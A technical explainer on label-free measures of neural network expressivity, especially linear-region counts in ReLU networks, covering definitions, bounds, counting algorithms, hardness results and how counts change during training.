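# Measuring a neural network's expressivity without labels or loss

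## What expressivity means for one trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. After training, the function is fixed. It takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and returns an output, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. Expressivity usually means how complicated a function a network can compute, or does compute. Researchers have proposed many measures of it, and a good share of them require neither the correct answers to a task nor the error that training reduces. Such measures would be useful if they worked, because correct answers are expensive to collect and people who download a model often get little besides its weights.

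### A ReLU network and its training

Most of this literature concerns feed-forward ReLU networks, which send the input through a series of layers in one direction. Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and replaces every negative entry with zero. That last operation is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, and each entry of a hidden layer is a unit, which is "on" when its value is positive. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, write a network with $L$ hidden layers in essentially this form:

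$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_\ell = \max(0,\; W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell), \qquad f(x) = W_{L+1} h_L + b_{L+1}$$

The architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the activation function (here ReLU). The parameters are the entries of all the matrices $W_\ell$ and vectors $b_\ell$. Since ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into linear regions and acts as a single affine function on each.

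Training needs examples labelled with the correct answers. A loss function measures the disagreement between the network's outputs and the labels as one number, and training repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. One pass through the training examples is an epoch. Researchers also hold back some labelled examples to test the network on inputs it never trained on. The loss on the training examples is the training loss, and the loss on the held-back ones is the test loss. A network generalises when it also does well on the held-back examples.

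Many of the measures also rely on singular values. A matrix $W$ turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one), and the singular values of $W$ are the half-lengths of that ellipsoid's axes. The largest is the spectral norm $\lVert W \rVert$, which is the maximum factor by which $W$ can multiply a vector's length. For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, the singular values are 3 and 1 and the spectral norm is 3. For a matrix with a single row, the spectral norm is the Euclidean length of the row. The squares of the singular values are eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, and their distribution is the weight spectrum.

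ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) treats this kind of bound as well known and gives a tighter one. The product of spectral norms is a natural first candidate for a complexity measure, and it is the test case below.

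### Capacity, realised complexity and performance

The word "expressivity" covers at least three things. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, a survey, separate two of them. One is capacity, the range of functions an architecture can compute over all settings of its parameters. The other is the complexity of the single function that one setting computes, which they call effective complexity and which goes here by the name realised complexity. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all functions the architecture can compute, the two stand in a simple relation:

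$$\text{capacity}(\mathcal{H}) = \sup \{\, \text{complexity}(h) : h \in \mathcal{H} \,\}$$

Capacity is the upper limit on realised complexity. Their example is the family $ax^2 + bx + c$, whose capacity is quadratic whatever the coefficients are. With $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 1$, however, the function is $x + 1$, a straight line.

Performance on a task is the third thing, and researchers often include it in expressivity without saying so. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, describe expressivity as the way architecture affects the functions a network can compute "and its ensuing performance". *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns* (2026) equates more linear regions with higher expressivity and uses that idea to build a score for judging networks before training. Networks with more regions may perform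 better in some settings, but that is an empirical claim, not part of the definition of expressivity.

A network can have high capacity but low realised complexity, and neither determines its accuracy on a task. For example, a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units each has about nine million weights between the hidden layers alone. If all its weights and biases are zero, its capacity is still large, because capacity depends on the architecture, but its realised complexity is as low as possible, because it outputs zero for every input. The same network is right about one time in ten on a task with ten equally common classes, and always right on a task whose correct output is always zero. In the opposite case, a network that has memorised random labels can compute a very intricate function that is useless on new inputs. Modern networks have more than enough parameters to fit random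 labels, as Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Double Descent*.

Ordinary trained networks show milder versions of the same gap. Qi and colleagues trained small fully connected ReLU networks on low-dimensional inputs with random labels, made the task harder by adding samples, and counted exactly how many linear regions each trained network had inside a bounded part of input space. Harder tasks could produce far fewer regions, even though the networks' capacity was unchanged. In the hardest cases, the drop often coincided with a failure to form usable decision boundaries, so a low count there was a symptom of training that had gone badly. The result covers only small networks and one artificial kind of difficulty, but it shows that realised complexity need not rise as a task gets harder.

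Hu and colleagues' quantity, which is a property of one fixed function, is easy to confuse with what Nakkiran and colleagues call "effective model complexity" because the names are nearly the same. Nakkiran and colleagues' quantity is the largest number of training samples on which a training procedure reaches roughly zero training error, so it depends on the procedure and the source of labelled data.

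### What information a measure requires

Measures also differ in what you need to compute them. The table lists these requirements from least to most, and each row includes everything above it, except where real inputs replace synthetic ones.

| Information required | Example |
|---|---|
| Architecture only | Number of parameters; the maximum number of linear regions over all weight settings |
| Parameters | Product of the layers' spectral norms |
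| Parameters and synthetic inputs | Length of the output curve as the input moves around a circle through random points |
| Parameters and real inputs without labels | Density of linear-region boundaries near the training images |
| Labels | Test loss; accuracy; margin (how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next best) |

A parameter-only measure uses only information from the first two rows, while a label-free measure may use anything except labels. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) mostly studies second-row measures, based on the size and spectral shape of the weight matrices, and compares them with margin-based measures, which need data.

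Many measures advertised as data-free require real, unlabelled inputs. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, write that their local complexity measure "does not rely on the dataset, labels, or loss function" used in training. The formula contains none of these, but to compute it they build small neighbourhoods around 1,024 training, test or random samples and count the region boundaries that cross them. With random samples, the measure needs only synthetic inputs. However, their main finding is that boundaries move away from the training points late in training, and checking this requires those points. The score in *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns* also requires a batch of inputs, although it requires no training.

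Two people who feed different images to the same network can get different values from a measure that uses inputs, so the value describes the network together with a choice of inputs. Parameter-only measures avoid that problem, but they don't account for where in input space the network will operate. Even these measures depend on the labels, which shaped the parameters during training, but that doesn't mean anyone can recover the labels from the parameters.

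### Same function, same number

A measure of realised complexity should depend only on the function the network computes. Many different parameter settings compute the same function, but some popular measures give them very different values.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, list two standard ways to change a network's parameters without changing its function. The first is to reorder the units within a layer, along with their weights. The second, the rescaling symmetry, is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. The multiplication and division cancel because ReLU satisfies $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$ for positive $c$.

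A network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases is enough to see the consequences. Let

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(x) = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$$

The spectral norm of $W_1$ is 1 and that of $W_2$ is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, so the product is 1.41. Now rescale the first hidden unit by 10:

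$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(3, -2)$, the hidden values were $(3, 0)$ and the output was 3. After the rescaling, the hidden values are $(30, 0)$ and the output is still $0.1 \times 30 = 3$. The same cancellation happens for every other input, so the function does not change and its Lipschitz constant remains $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The spectral norms are now 10 and $\sqrt{0.01 + 1} \approx 1.005$, and their product is 10.05. This is still a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it is about seven times too large. For any scaling factor $c \ge 1$, the product is $\sqrt{c^2 + 1}$, which grows without limit as $c$ increases.

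Whether a metric changes under rescaling depends on which weights are rescaled. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, consider scaling a whole layer, multiplying all of $W_1$ by $b$ and dividing all of $W_2$ by $b$. They prove that a suitable $b$ pushes the spectral norm of a layer, and several related norms, above or below any chosen value. The product of the two layers' norms does not change, because $b$ cancels. They note that quantities built from ratios of eigenvalues within one layer do not change either. One example is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Rescaling a single unit can change the stable rank, which drops from 2 to 1.01 for $W_1$ in the example above.

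Some quantities do not change under rescaling. In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output. In the example, the path through the first unit has product $1 \times 1$ before the rescaling and $10 \times 0.1$ after it, and the sum over all paths is 2 both times. However, other changes to the weights can alter the path products without changing the function. In a deeper network, a unit whose incoming weights and bias are all negative, and whose inputs come from other ReLU units, always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the function, but changing them alters the path products. Grillo and Montúfar show that redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling can persist even in networks where no unit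 can be removed without changing the function.

The reasoning behind this test goes back to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), which applied it to the flatness of the loss around a solution. Two parameter settings that compute the same function generalise equally well, so a quantity that differs between them cannot by itself explain generalisation. That seems right, but a measure that fails the test could still correlate usefully with generalisation among networks that people actually train, because ordinary training does not visit every rescaling. For instance, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights would strongly discourage the rescaled version above, where that sum is 102.01 instead of 4. Such a correlation depends on the training recipe, so anyone who changes the recipe has to check it again.

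### Four ways to follow training

Papers often report that a measure "tracks" training. This can mean four different things, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim about a measure is that it changes over epochs, because training changes the parameters and so changes nearly any function of them. The direction of the change can depend on the initial weights. In *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) tracked the length of the curve that a network's layers produce as the input moves along a path. Training shortened the curve when the initial weights had a large variance (a setting of 16) and lengthened it when the variance was small (a setting of 3).

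A measure may also correlate with the training loss. Training loss mostly falls over a run, so any quantity that drifts steadily in one direction will correlate with it, even if it has no connection to what the network has learned. Runs in which the loss stalls or falls at different speeds are more informative.

It is much harder for a measure to track test loss, because test loss can reverse direction while training loss keeps falling, and a measure that merely drifts in one direction cannot reproduce that. Grokking and double descent are good tests of whether a measure can. Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached its ceiling. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, gave the first example, with a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) trained on half of all the division problems modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to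 perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-back problems improved very little until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. Double descent is a fall, a rise and a second fall in test error as either model size or training time grows. Nakkiran and colleagues found both forms in image classifiers, most strongly when some of the training labels were deliberately wrong, with the peak near the point where the network can only just fit its training data. Grokking and double descent can also occur together. In Power and colleagues' division run, the held-back loss climbed from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it came down again.

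These trials are somewhat unusual. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that neither phenomenon appears much in practical training, and that known cases of grokking mostly involve small algorithmic datasets or artificially inflated initial weights. Humayun and colleagues say grokking is widespread, but much of their evidence concerns delayed accuracy on adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes) when ordinary test accuracy had already risen. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for delayed generalisation at ten checkpoints of the language model OLMoE, and judges generalisation by benchmark tasks because test loss on individual tokens is a poor guide to performance on those tasks. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also notes that the delay can have different causes even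 when learning curves look similar, so success on one grokking run may not carry over to another.

Finally, a measure may rank finished networks, so that sorting them by the measure roughly sorts them by test performance. This is the claim that matters to someone choosing between downloaded models, and it is separate from the other three. A measure could track test loss within every run and still be useless for ranking if wider networks always get larger values. Conversely, the number of parameters never changes during a run, so it cannot track any loss, but it can still rank networks of different sizes. That ranking is sometimes wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers of varying width with 15% of the labels wrong and found a range of sizes in which larger networks had higher test error.

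## Linear regions: definition, limits and counting

A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, and counting the pieces is an established way to measure the function's complexity. The count requires no labels or loss, and counting over the whole input space doesn't require inputs from a dataset either. However, researchers disagree about what counts as one piece, and an exact count over the whole input space is feasible only for small networks.

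### Why a ReLU network is piecewise linear

The activation pattern of an input is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off. Once you know the pattern, ReLU only multiplies each unit's value by 1 or 0, so a diagonal matrix $D_\ell$ of ones and zeros can stand in for it in layer $\ell$. The whole network then collapses into one affine function:

$$f(x) = Ax + c, \qquad A = W_{L+1} D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1$$

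The vector $c$ collects what the biases contribute. All inputs with the same pattern share the same $A$ and $c$, and together they form an activation region. Raghu and colleagues prove that these regions are convex polytopes (polygons when the input is two-dimensional).

A boundary between activation regions lies where some unit's pre-activation, its value before ReLU, crosses zero. For a first-layer unit with two inputs, this boundary is a straight line. A second-layer unit's pre-activation is a different affine function of the input on each side of that line, so its boundary can bend where it crosses the line. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the boundaries "bent hyperplanes" for this reason.

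A linear region is a maximal connected part of input space on which the network is a single affine function. It can contain several activation regions. For example, if every unit in the last hidden layer is off across two neighbouring activation regions, the output is the same constant on both.

### Six definitions and four different counts

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a region in the literature, no two of them equivalent. They illustrate the differences with a network that has inputs $x$ and $y$, two hidden layers of three units and no biases. Its first layer computes $\max(0,x)$, $\max(0,y)$ and $\max(0,-y)$, and the whole network computes

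$$f(x,y) = \max(-y,\ \min(0,-x))$$

| Definition | What counts as one region | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, leaving out regions with no area | 5 |
| Convex region | A convex piece, when the plane is cut into as few as possible | 4 |
| Open connected region | A maximal open connected set with one affine function | 3 |
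| Closed connected region | The same with closed sets | 3 |
| Affine region | All the full-dimensional parts with one affine function, connected or not | 3 |

The function takes three forms: 0, $-x$ and $-y$. The form $-y$ covers three proper activation regions that touch along their edges, so the five proper regions merge into three. The three regions where the function is $-y$ form a 225-degree wedge. A convex piece cannot have an angle above 180 degrees, so the wedge has to be split in two, which makes the convex count four. The two extra activation regions are the halves of the line $y = 0$, where both $y$-units are off.

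The last three definitions can also give different counts. The function $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-y) - \max(0,x-y)$ is zero on two opposite quarter-planes that meet only at the origin. Closed sets can join at a single point, so the closed definition counts the quarter-planes as one region, while the open definition counts two. The counts never increase as you go down the table.

Differing definitions have led to mistakes. *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2022) adopts the closed definition, but Stargalla and colleagues point out that its algorithm fits the open one after a small correction. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses "linear region" for what most others call an activation region. Hanin and Rolnick show that for typical parameters most activation regions lie in different linear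 regions, so the two counts are often close. The difference can matter in small networks, however. Wang's example has seven activation regions and five linear regions.

The choice of definition also affects whether the count measures realised complexity. Such a measure should depend only on the function, as the last four definitions do, but activation regions depend on the parameters. The rescaling symmetry leaves them unchanged, since multiplying a pre-activation by a positive number does not move its zeros. But adding a first-layer unit with an outgoing weight of zero can change them, because the new unit's boundary cuts existing activation regions in two while the function stays the same. Below, "linear region" means the open connected kind.

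### The tent map

A small example shows how depth multiplies regions, and how easily a change of weights removes them. Two ReLU units can compute the tent map:

$$T(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

On the interval $[0, 1]$, $T$ rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 until $x = 1/2$, then falls back to 0 with slope $-2$, so it has two linear pieces.

Feeding the output into a second copy of the same two units gives $T(T(x))$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the second copy's input rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the graph of $T(T(x))$ has two tents, made of four linear pieces. A third copy gives $T(T(T(x)))$, a zigzag of eight pieces with slopes alternating between 8 and $-8$. This network has three hidden layers and six units in total. Each further layer of two units would double the number of pieces.

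Next, halve the first layer's output by changing its outgoing weights from 2 and $-4$ to 1 and $-2$. The second layer now receives $T(x)/2$, which never exceeds 1/2, so the unit that turns on above 1/2 stays off. The other unit doubles its input and so undoes the halving. The second layer therefore passes on $T(x)$ unchanged, and the third layer folds it once, which leaves four pieces:

$$T\big(T(\tfrac{1}{2}T(x))\big) = T(T(x))$$

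If you halve the second layer's output as well, two pieces remain. The architecture and its capacity are the same in all three cases, but the realised count differs. Halving only the third layer's output would leave all eight pieces, because no later layer folds it.

Region counts are limited because they don't measure how much the slope changes between regions. For example, if $T$ is the tent map, $x + 0.001\,T(T(T(x)))$ has eight pieces, as $T(T(T(x)))$ does, but its slopes are all between 0.992 and 1.008, so its graph would look like a straight line.

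### How many regions an architecture allows

With $N$ hidden units there are $2^N$ conceivable activation patterns, so no network has more than $2^N$ linear regions. For a single hidden layer the exact maximum is known. Each unit contributes one hyperplane, and a theorem that Zaslavsky proved in 1975 says how many parts $k$ hyperplanes can cut an $m$-dimensional space into:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{k}{j}$$

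For instance, three lines divide a plane into at most $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$ parts. Hyperplanes reach the maximum when they are in general position, which in the plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Random weights almost surely put the hyperplanes of a fully connected layer in general position. Xiong and colleagues show that convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across an image, usually produce fewer parts than the maximum.

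*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) extended the geometric argument to deep networks, and Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, strengthened the result. For $m$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers with widths $k_1, \dots, k_L$, each at least $m$, they prove that some setting of the weights gives at least this many linear regions:

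$$\left(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{k_\ell}{m} \right\rfloor^{m}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{k_L}{j}$$

Their proof generalises the tent map. They divide each layer's units into $m$ groups, one for each input coordinate. A group of $p$ units folds its coordinate $p$ times onto the interval from 0 to 1. With $p = 2$, this is the tent map with a rescaled input. Folding all $m$ coordinates maps $p^m$ cubes of input space onto the same cube, so any pattern the later layers produce on one appears in all of them. The last hidden layer cuts the folded cube with hyperplanes in general position, which gives the sum on the right.

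For two inputs and three layers of four units, the formula guarantees $4 \times 4 \times 11 = 176$ regions. A single layer with the same 12 units can have at most 79. With six layers of four units, the guarantee rises to 11,264, while a single layer of 24 units can have at most 301. The 2013 version of the bound lacked the exponent $m$ and would have guaranteed only 44 regions in the three-layer case, too few to show an advantage for depth.

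Raghu and colleagues also prove an upper bound. A network with $L$ hidden layers of $k$ units each has at most $O(k^{mL})$ activation patterns, whatever its weights, where $m$ is the number of inputs. For fixed $L$ and $m$, this bound grows at the same rate as the lower bound as the layers get wider, so the maximum is exponential in depth.

Along a straight line through input space there is a simpler limit. On any stretch of the line where the earlier layers don't switch, a unit's pre-activation is affine and can cross zero only once. A layer of $k_\ell$ units therefore cuts each stretch into at most $k_\ell + 1$ parts, and Qi and colleagues multiply over the layers:

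$$\text{pieces along a line} \;\le\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} (k_\ell + 1)$$

For the tent network this gives $3^3 = 27$. The lower bound guarantees that some setting of the weights and biases gives the same architecture at least 12 pieces on the real line. The tent network has 10, eight in the zigzag and a flat one on each side.

The same inequality gives the smallest network that could, in principle, reproduce a function with a given number of pieces, but training needs a far larger one. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three equal hidden layers on one-dimensional functions with a known number of pieces. They counted a network as successful if its error was at most 0.02 everywhere on a dense grid. For a function with four pieces, the inequality requires at least two units in total, but the smallest network that succeeded had 108. For 24 and 32 pieces, none of their networks succeeded,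 although the largest had 192 units and a theoretical limit of 274,625 pieces. A longer or better-tuned training run might have done better, but the gap is so wide that the limit is a poor guide to what training will find.

### How many regions random weights produce

The exponential constructions depend on carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a network that computes a sawtooth much like the repeated tent, and most of the teeth vanished. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that their regions survive any sufficiently small change to the parameters. Both can be right, because the change may have to be very small.

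Hanin and Rolnick studied how many linear regions to expect when all the weights and biases are random, as they are before training. For a network with one input, the expected number of regions in an interval is roughly proportional to the interval's length times the total number of units. The same holds along a fixed line through a higher-dimensional input space, so ten layers of 100 units should give about as many regions along the line as two layers of 500.

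Each unit adds a boundary wherever its incoming signal, plotted along the line, crosses the level set by its bias. If that level is random, many crossings are likely only if the signal swings up and down many times over a wide range, which requires steep slopes. With moderate slopes, the signal usually crosses the level only a few times. The tent network avoids this limit because its biases are set at exactly the levels the signal keeps returning to.

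The upper bound for a ReLU network with one input is

$$\frac{\text{expected number of boundaries}}{\text{length of the interval}} \;\le\; 2\, C_{\text{grad}}\, C_{\text{bias}}\, N$$

It holds under these assumptions:

- The weights have a joint probability density, and so does any group of biases once all the other parameters are fixed. This rules out setting all biases to zero, a common way to start training.
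- The weights and biases are independent of one another.
- The average steepness of each unit's pre-activation, as a function of the input, is at most $C_{\text{grad}}$ everywhere.
- The probability density of each bias never exceeds $C_{\text{bias}}$.

Neither constant can be ignored. If the weights are symmetric around zero and their variance is 2 divided by the number of incoming connections, a standard choice, then $C_{\text{grad}}$ has the form $Ce^{C\sum_\ell 1/k_\ell}$. With $L$ layers of equal width $k$, the exponent is proportional to $L/k$. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the number of units only if width grows at least as fast as depth. If depth grows while width stays fixed, the bound grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick reply, in effect, that networks with a large $L/k$ are too unstable to train anyway.

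The experiments drew biases with a standard deviation of 0.001, so $C_{\text{bias}}$, their peak density, is about 400. With that value, the theorem alone would allow hundreds of boundaries per unit on a line segment of length 1. But the untrained networks had almost exactly one region per unit when measured along lines through the origin and a random image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Part of the explanation is that multiplying every bias by the same positive number stretches the whole pattern of regions without changing how many there are. Small biases therefore crowd the regions together near the origin, and the bound has to hold even where they are most crowded.

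Hanin and Rolnick's paper on activation patterns extends the result to regions of full dimension. Under similar assumptions, with no shared weights, the expected number of activation regions per unit volume in a large enough cube is at most $(TN)^m/m!$ when $N \ge m$, where $T$ depends on the same two constants. When $N < m$, the bound is $2^N$. The first bound is informative in two dimensions. They expect $T = 1$ to be about right for the total over the whole plane, which gives around $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions for three layers of 32 units. Untrained networks of that shape had about that many.

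The bound is almost uninformative for the full space of MNIST images, which has 784 dimensions. For a network with 1,000 units, $N^m/m!$ is about $10^{421}$, far above the trivial limit of $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. The evidence that realised counts fall far below the maximum therefore comes almost entirely from lines and planes.

For very narrow networks, the expected count can fall with depth. Wang proves that a network with one unit in each of $L$ hidden layers has at most $1 + 2(3/4)^{L-1}$ linear regions on average, if the weights and biases are independent with densities symmetric around zero. With ten layers, this bound is about 1.15. If a layer's only unit is off, no information about the input gets past it, and each extra layer adds another chance of this happening. Wang concludes that, for a fixed number of units, shallow random networks generally have more linear regions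 than deep ones, whereas Hanin and Rolnick predict roughly equal numbers. The two results mostly describe different networks, since Wang's simulations used ten hidden units in total and Hanin and Rolnick's prediction is for wide layers.

These results are for networks with random parameters. Training makes the weights and biases depend on one another, and no theorem guarantees that the two constants stay small during training, so experiments are needed to find out how the region counts change.

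### Counting regions exactly

Counting linear regions exactly along a line is straightforward. Qi and colleagues pass a list of intervals through the network one layer at a time. Every unit in the next layer has an affine pre-activation on each interval, so they solve for its zero and split the interval there if the zero lies inside.

For the tent network, the list begins as the single interval from 0 to 1. The first layer splits it at 1/2. The second layer has a threshold of 1/2 and receives $2x$ on the left half and $2 - 2x$ on the right, so it adds splits at $x = 1/4$ and $x = 3/4$. The third layer adds splits at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and the program returns eight intervals.

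The published method splits wherever any unit switches, even if the switch doesn't affect the output. It may therefore produce more intervals than the function has affine pieces, so a careful count would also merge neighbouring intervals that have the same slope.

In two or more dimensions, Qi and colleagues restrict the count to a bounded domain such as a square, and move from cell to cell:

1. Choose an input in the domain and record its activation pattern.
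2. Use the pattern to write each unit's pre-activation as an affine function of the input. Each unit then gives one linear inequality, and together the inequalities describe the cell.
3. Find which inequalities form actual edges of the cell, since many are redundant. Wang's program does this with linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints.
4. Cross each edge, work out the pattern on the other side, and put that cell in a queue if it is new and overlaps the domain.
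5. Take the next cell from the queue and repeat until the queue is empty.

If the domain is convex, this search reaches every cell, because a straight path between two points of the domain never leaves it. Step 4 has to flip every unit that changes state at the crossing, which can be more than one because several units can share a boundary. In the six-unit example of Stargalla and colleagues, crossing the line $y = 0$ where $x$ is negative flips five units at once.

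The number of regions counted depends on the domain. For untrained networks with three layers of 32 units, Qi and colleagues found about 1,151 regions in the square from $-1$ to 1, while Hanin and Rolnick found about 4,608 on the whole plane. A count within a square will generally miss regions outside it, though some of the difference may come from how each team set the initial weights.

Networks that take images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so researchers usually count regions on a two-dimensional slice. Three images $p$, $q$ and $r$ define a plane, and every point on it has the form $p + s(q-p) + t(r-p)$. Substituting this into the first layer gives a network with two inputs, $s$ and $t$, and leaves the later layers unchanged. SplineCam (Humayun et al., 2023) computes every region in a bounded part of such a plane exactly and draws them along with the decision boundary, the line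 where the predicted class changes.

Hanin and Rolnick describe a simple way to compute a network's linear regions. Their program keeps a list of polygons and adds the network's units one by one. For each new unit, it evaluates the pre-activation at the corners of every polygon. If the sign differs between corners, the program splits the polygon along the line where the pre-activation is zero; otherwise it leaves the polygon whole. Unlike sampling points on a grid, this method cannot miss a small region.

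A slice gives an exact count for its own plane, but that plane is a tiny sample of the input space. Most points on a plane through three photographs are blends that don't look like real photographs. The count also depends on the definition of a region. An activation region is convex, so it appears in a slice at most once, and the number in the slice can never exceed the number in the whole space. A linear region need not be convex, so it can appear in the slice as several separate patches.

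### What the hardness results rule out

The exact methods become slow as networks grow, and there is strong reason to think no general method can avoid this. Wang proved that deciding whether a deep ReLU network has more than a given number of linear regions is NP-hard, so a method that always did this quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Stargalla and colleagues extended the result to much shallower networks.

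Checking whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region is easy, but computing the exact number is #P-hard under all six definitions. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The hardness comes from special arrangements in which many hyperplanes meet. If the hyperplanes are in general position, Zaslavsky's formula gives the number of activation regions directly.

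With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function. The proof takes a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables and builds a network with those variables as inputs, so each assignment of true and false is a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube. The network outputs zero except for a small bump at each corner that makes the formula true. If no assignment makes it true, the function is zero everywhere and has one region. Otherwise, the bumps create more regions. Deciding whether there is more than one region therefore also decides whether the formula has a solution, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

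Approximating the count is also hard in the worst case. For networks with three hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues shape the bumps so that each solution of the formula adds exactly $2^n$ linear regions. The network then has either one region or at least $2^n + 1$, and any estimate accurate enough to separate the two cases would again show whether the formula has a solution. With 20 inputs, this rules out a fast method that guarantees an answer within a factor of about a million. They also rule out fast randomised methods that are usually close to the right answer, unless a standard conjecture is false. These approximation proofs do not cover activation regions.

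These are worst-case results about networks built to encode logic puzzles. They rule out a tool that accepts any downloaded network and quickly returns a region count with a guarantee of accuracy. They don't show that regions are hard to count in trained networks, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster methods on those networks because evidence indicates that they have fewer regions. The results also don't rule out counting on lines and planes, where the number of inputs is fixed at one or two.

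Sampling random inputs and counting the distinct activation patterns gives only a lower bound on the number of activation regions. Qi and colleagues cite work by Balestriero and LeCun showing that uniform sampling becomes exponentially worse at finding small regions as the input dimension grows.

The same construction can make it hard to test whether a measure gives equal values to networks that compute the same function. Stargalla and colleagues show that checking whether two networks compute the same function is easy with one hidden layer, but with two or more, a fast general method could again be used to solve the logical formulas.

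## How region counts change during training

To see how training affects the number of linear regions, researchers save copies of a network's parameters during training, called checkpoints, and count the regions at each one. A full count is feasible only for small networks, so they count along a line, on a plane or inside a bounded domain. They have found that the count can hold steady, nearly quadruple or fall by more than 95%, depending on the task and where they counted.

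### Along a line, the count stays near the number of units

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 20 epochs with Adam. At each checkpoint they counted the regions along 100 lines, each through the origin and a random training image, and averaged the counts over six training runs. The count started at about one region per unit, dipped slightly early in training, recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value. By the end, the networks classified 95% to 98% of the test images correctly.

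The distance from a random point to the nearest region boundary did the opposite, growing quickly at first and then shrinking slowly. For a network with $N$ units, it stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout training. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that regions expand while the network learns patterns that generalise, then contract as it memorises individual images.

Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, ran a similar experiment on two-dimensional data, using networks with three hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. They trained each network ten times for 100 epochs, and the number of regions along lines again stayed close to the number of units.

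The networks in the MNIST experiment went from chance to near-perfect accuracy while the number of regions per unit barely changed. The count along lines like these therefore mostly reflects the size of the network and is a poor measure of what it has learned.

The number of regions on a plane grows roughly as the square of the number along a line, so a 50% rise along lines would more than double the count on a plane. Hanin and Rolnick's network with three layers of 64 units had about 40,000 regions on a plane through three MNIST images, close to the square of its total number of units (192² = 36,864).

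### Random labels: growth with few samples, collapse with many

The random-label experiment by Qi and colleagues produced much larger changes. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units on random points in the square from $-1$ to 1 and counted every region inside it. Adding points makes the task harder, because a network can memorise random labels but has no pattern to learn. These are the mean counts over five runs at selected checkpoints:

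| Training points | Epoch 0 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 10,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 938 | 1,219 | 1,784 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 949 | 1,511 | 2,730 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,030 | 1,288 | 2,233 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 824 | 1,457 | 1,360 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
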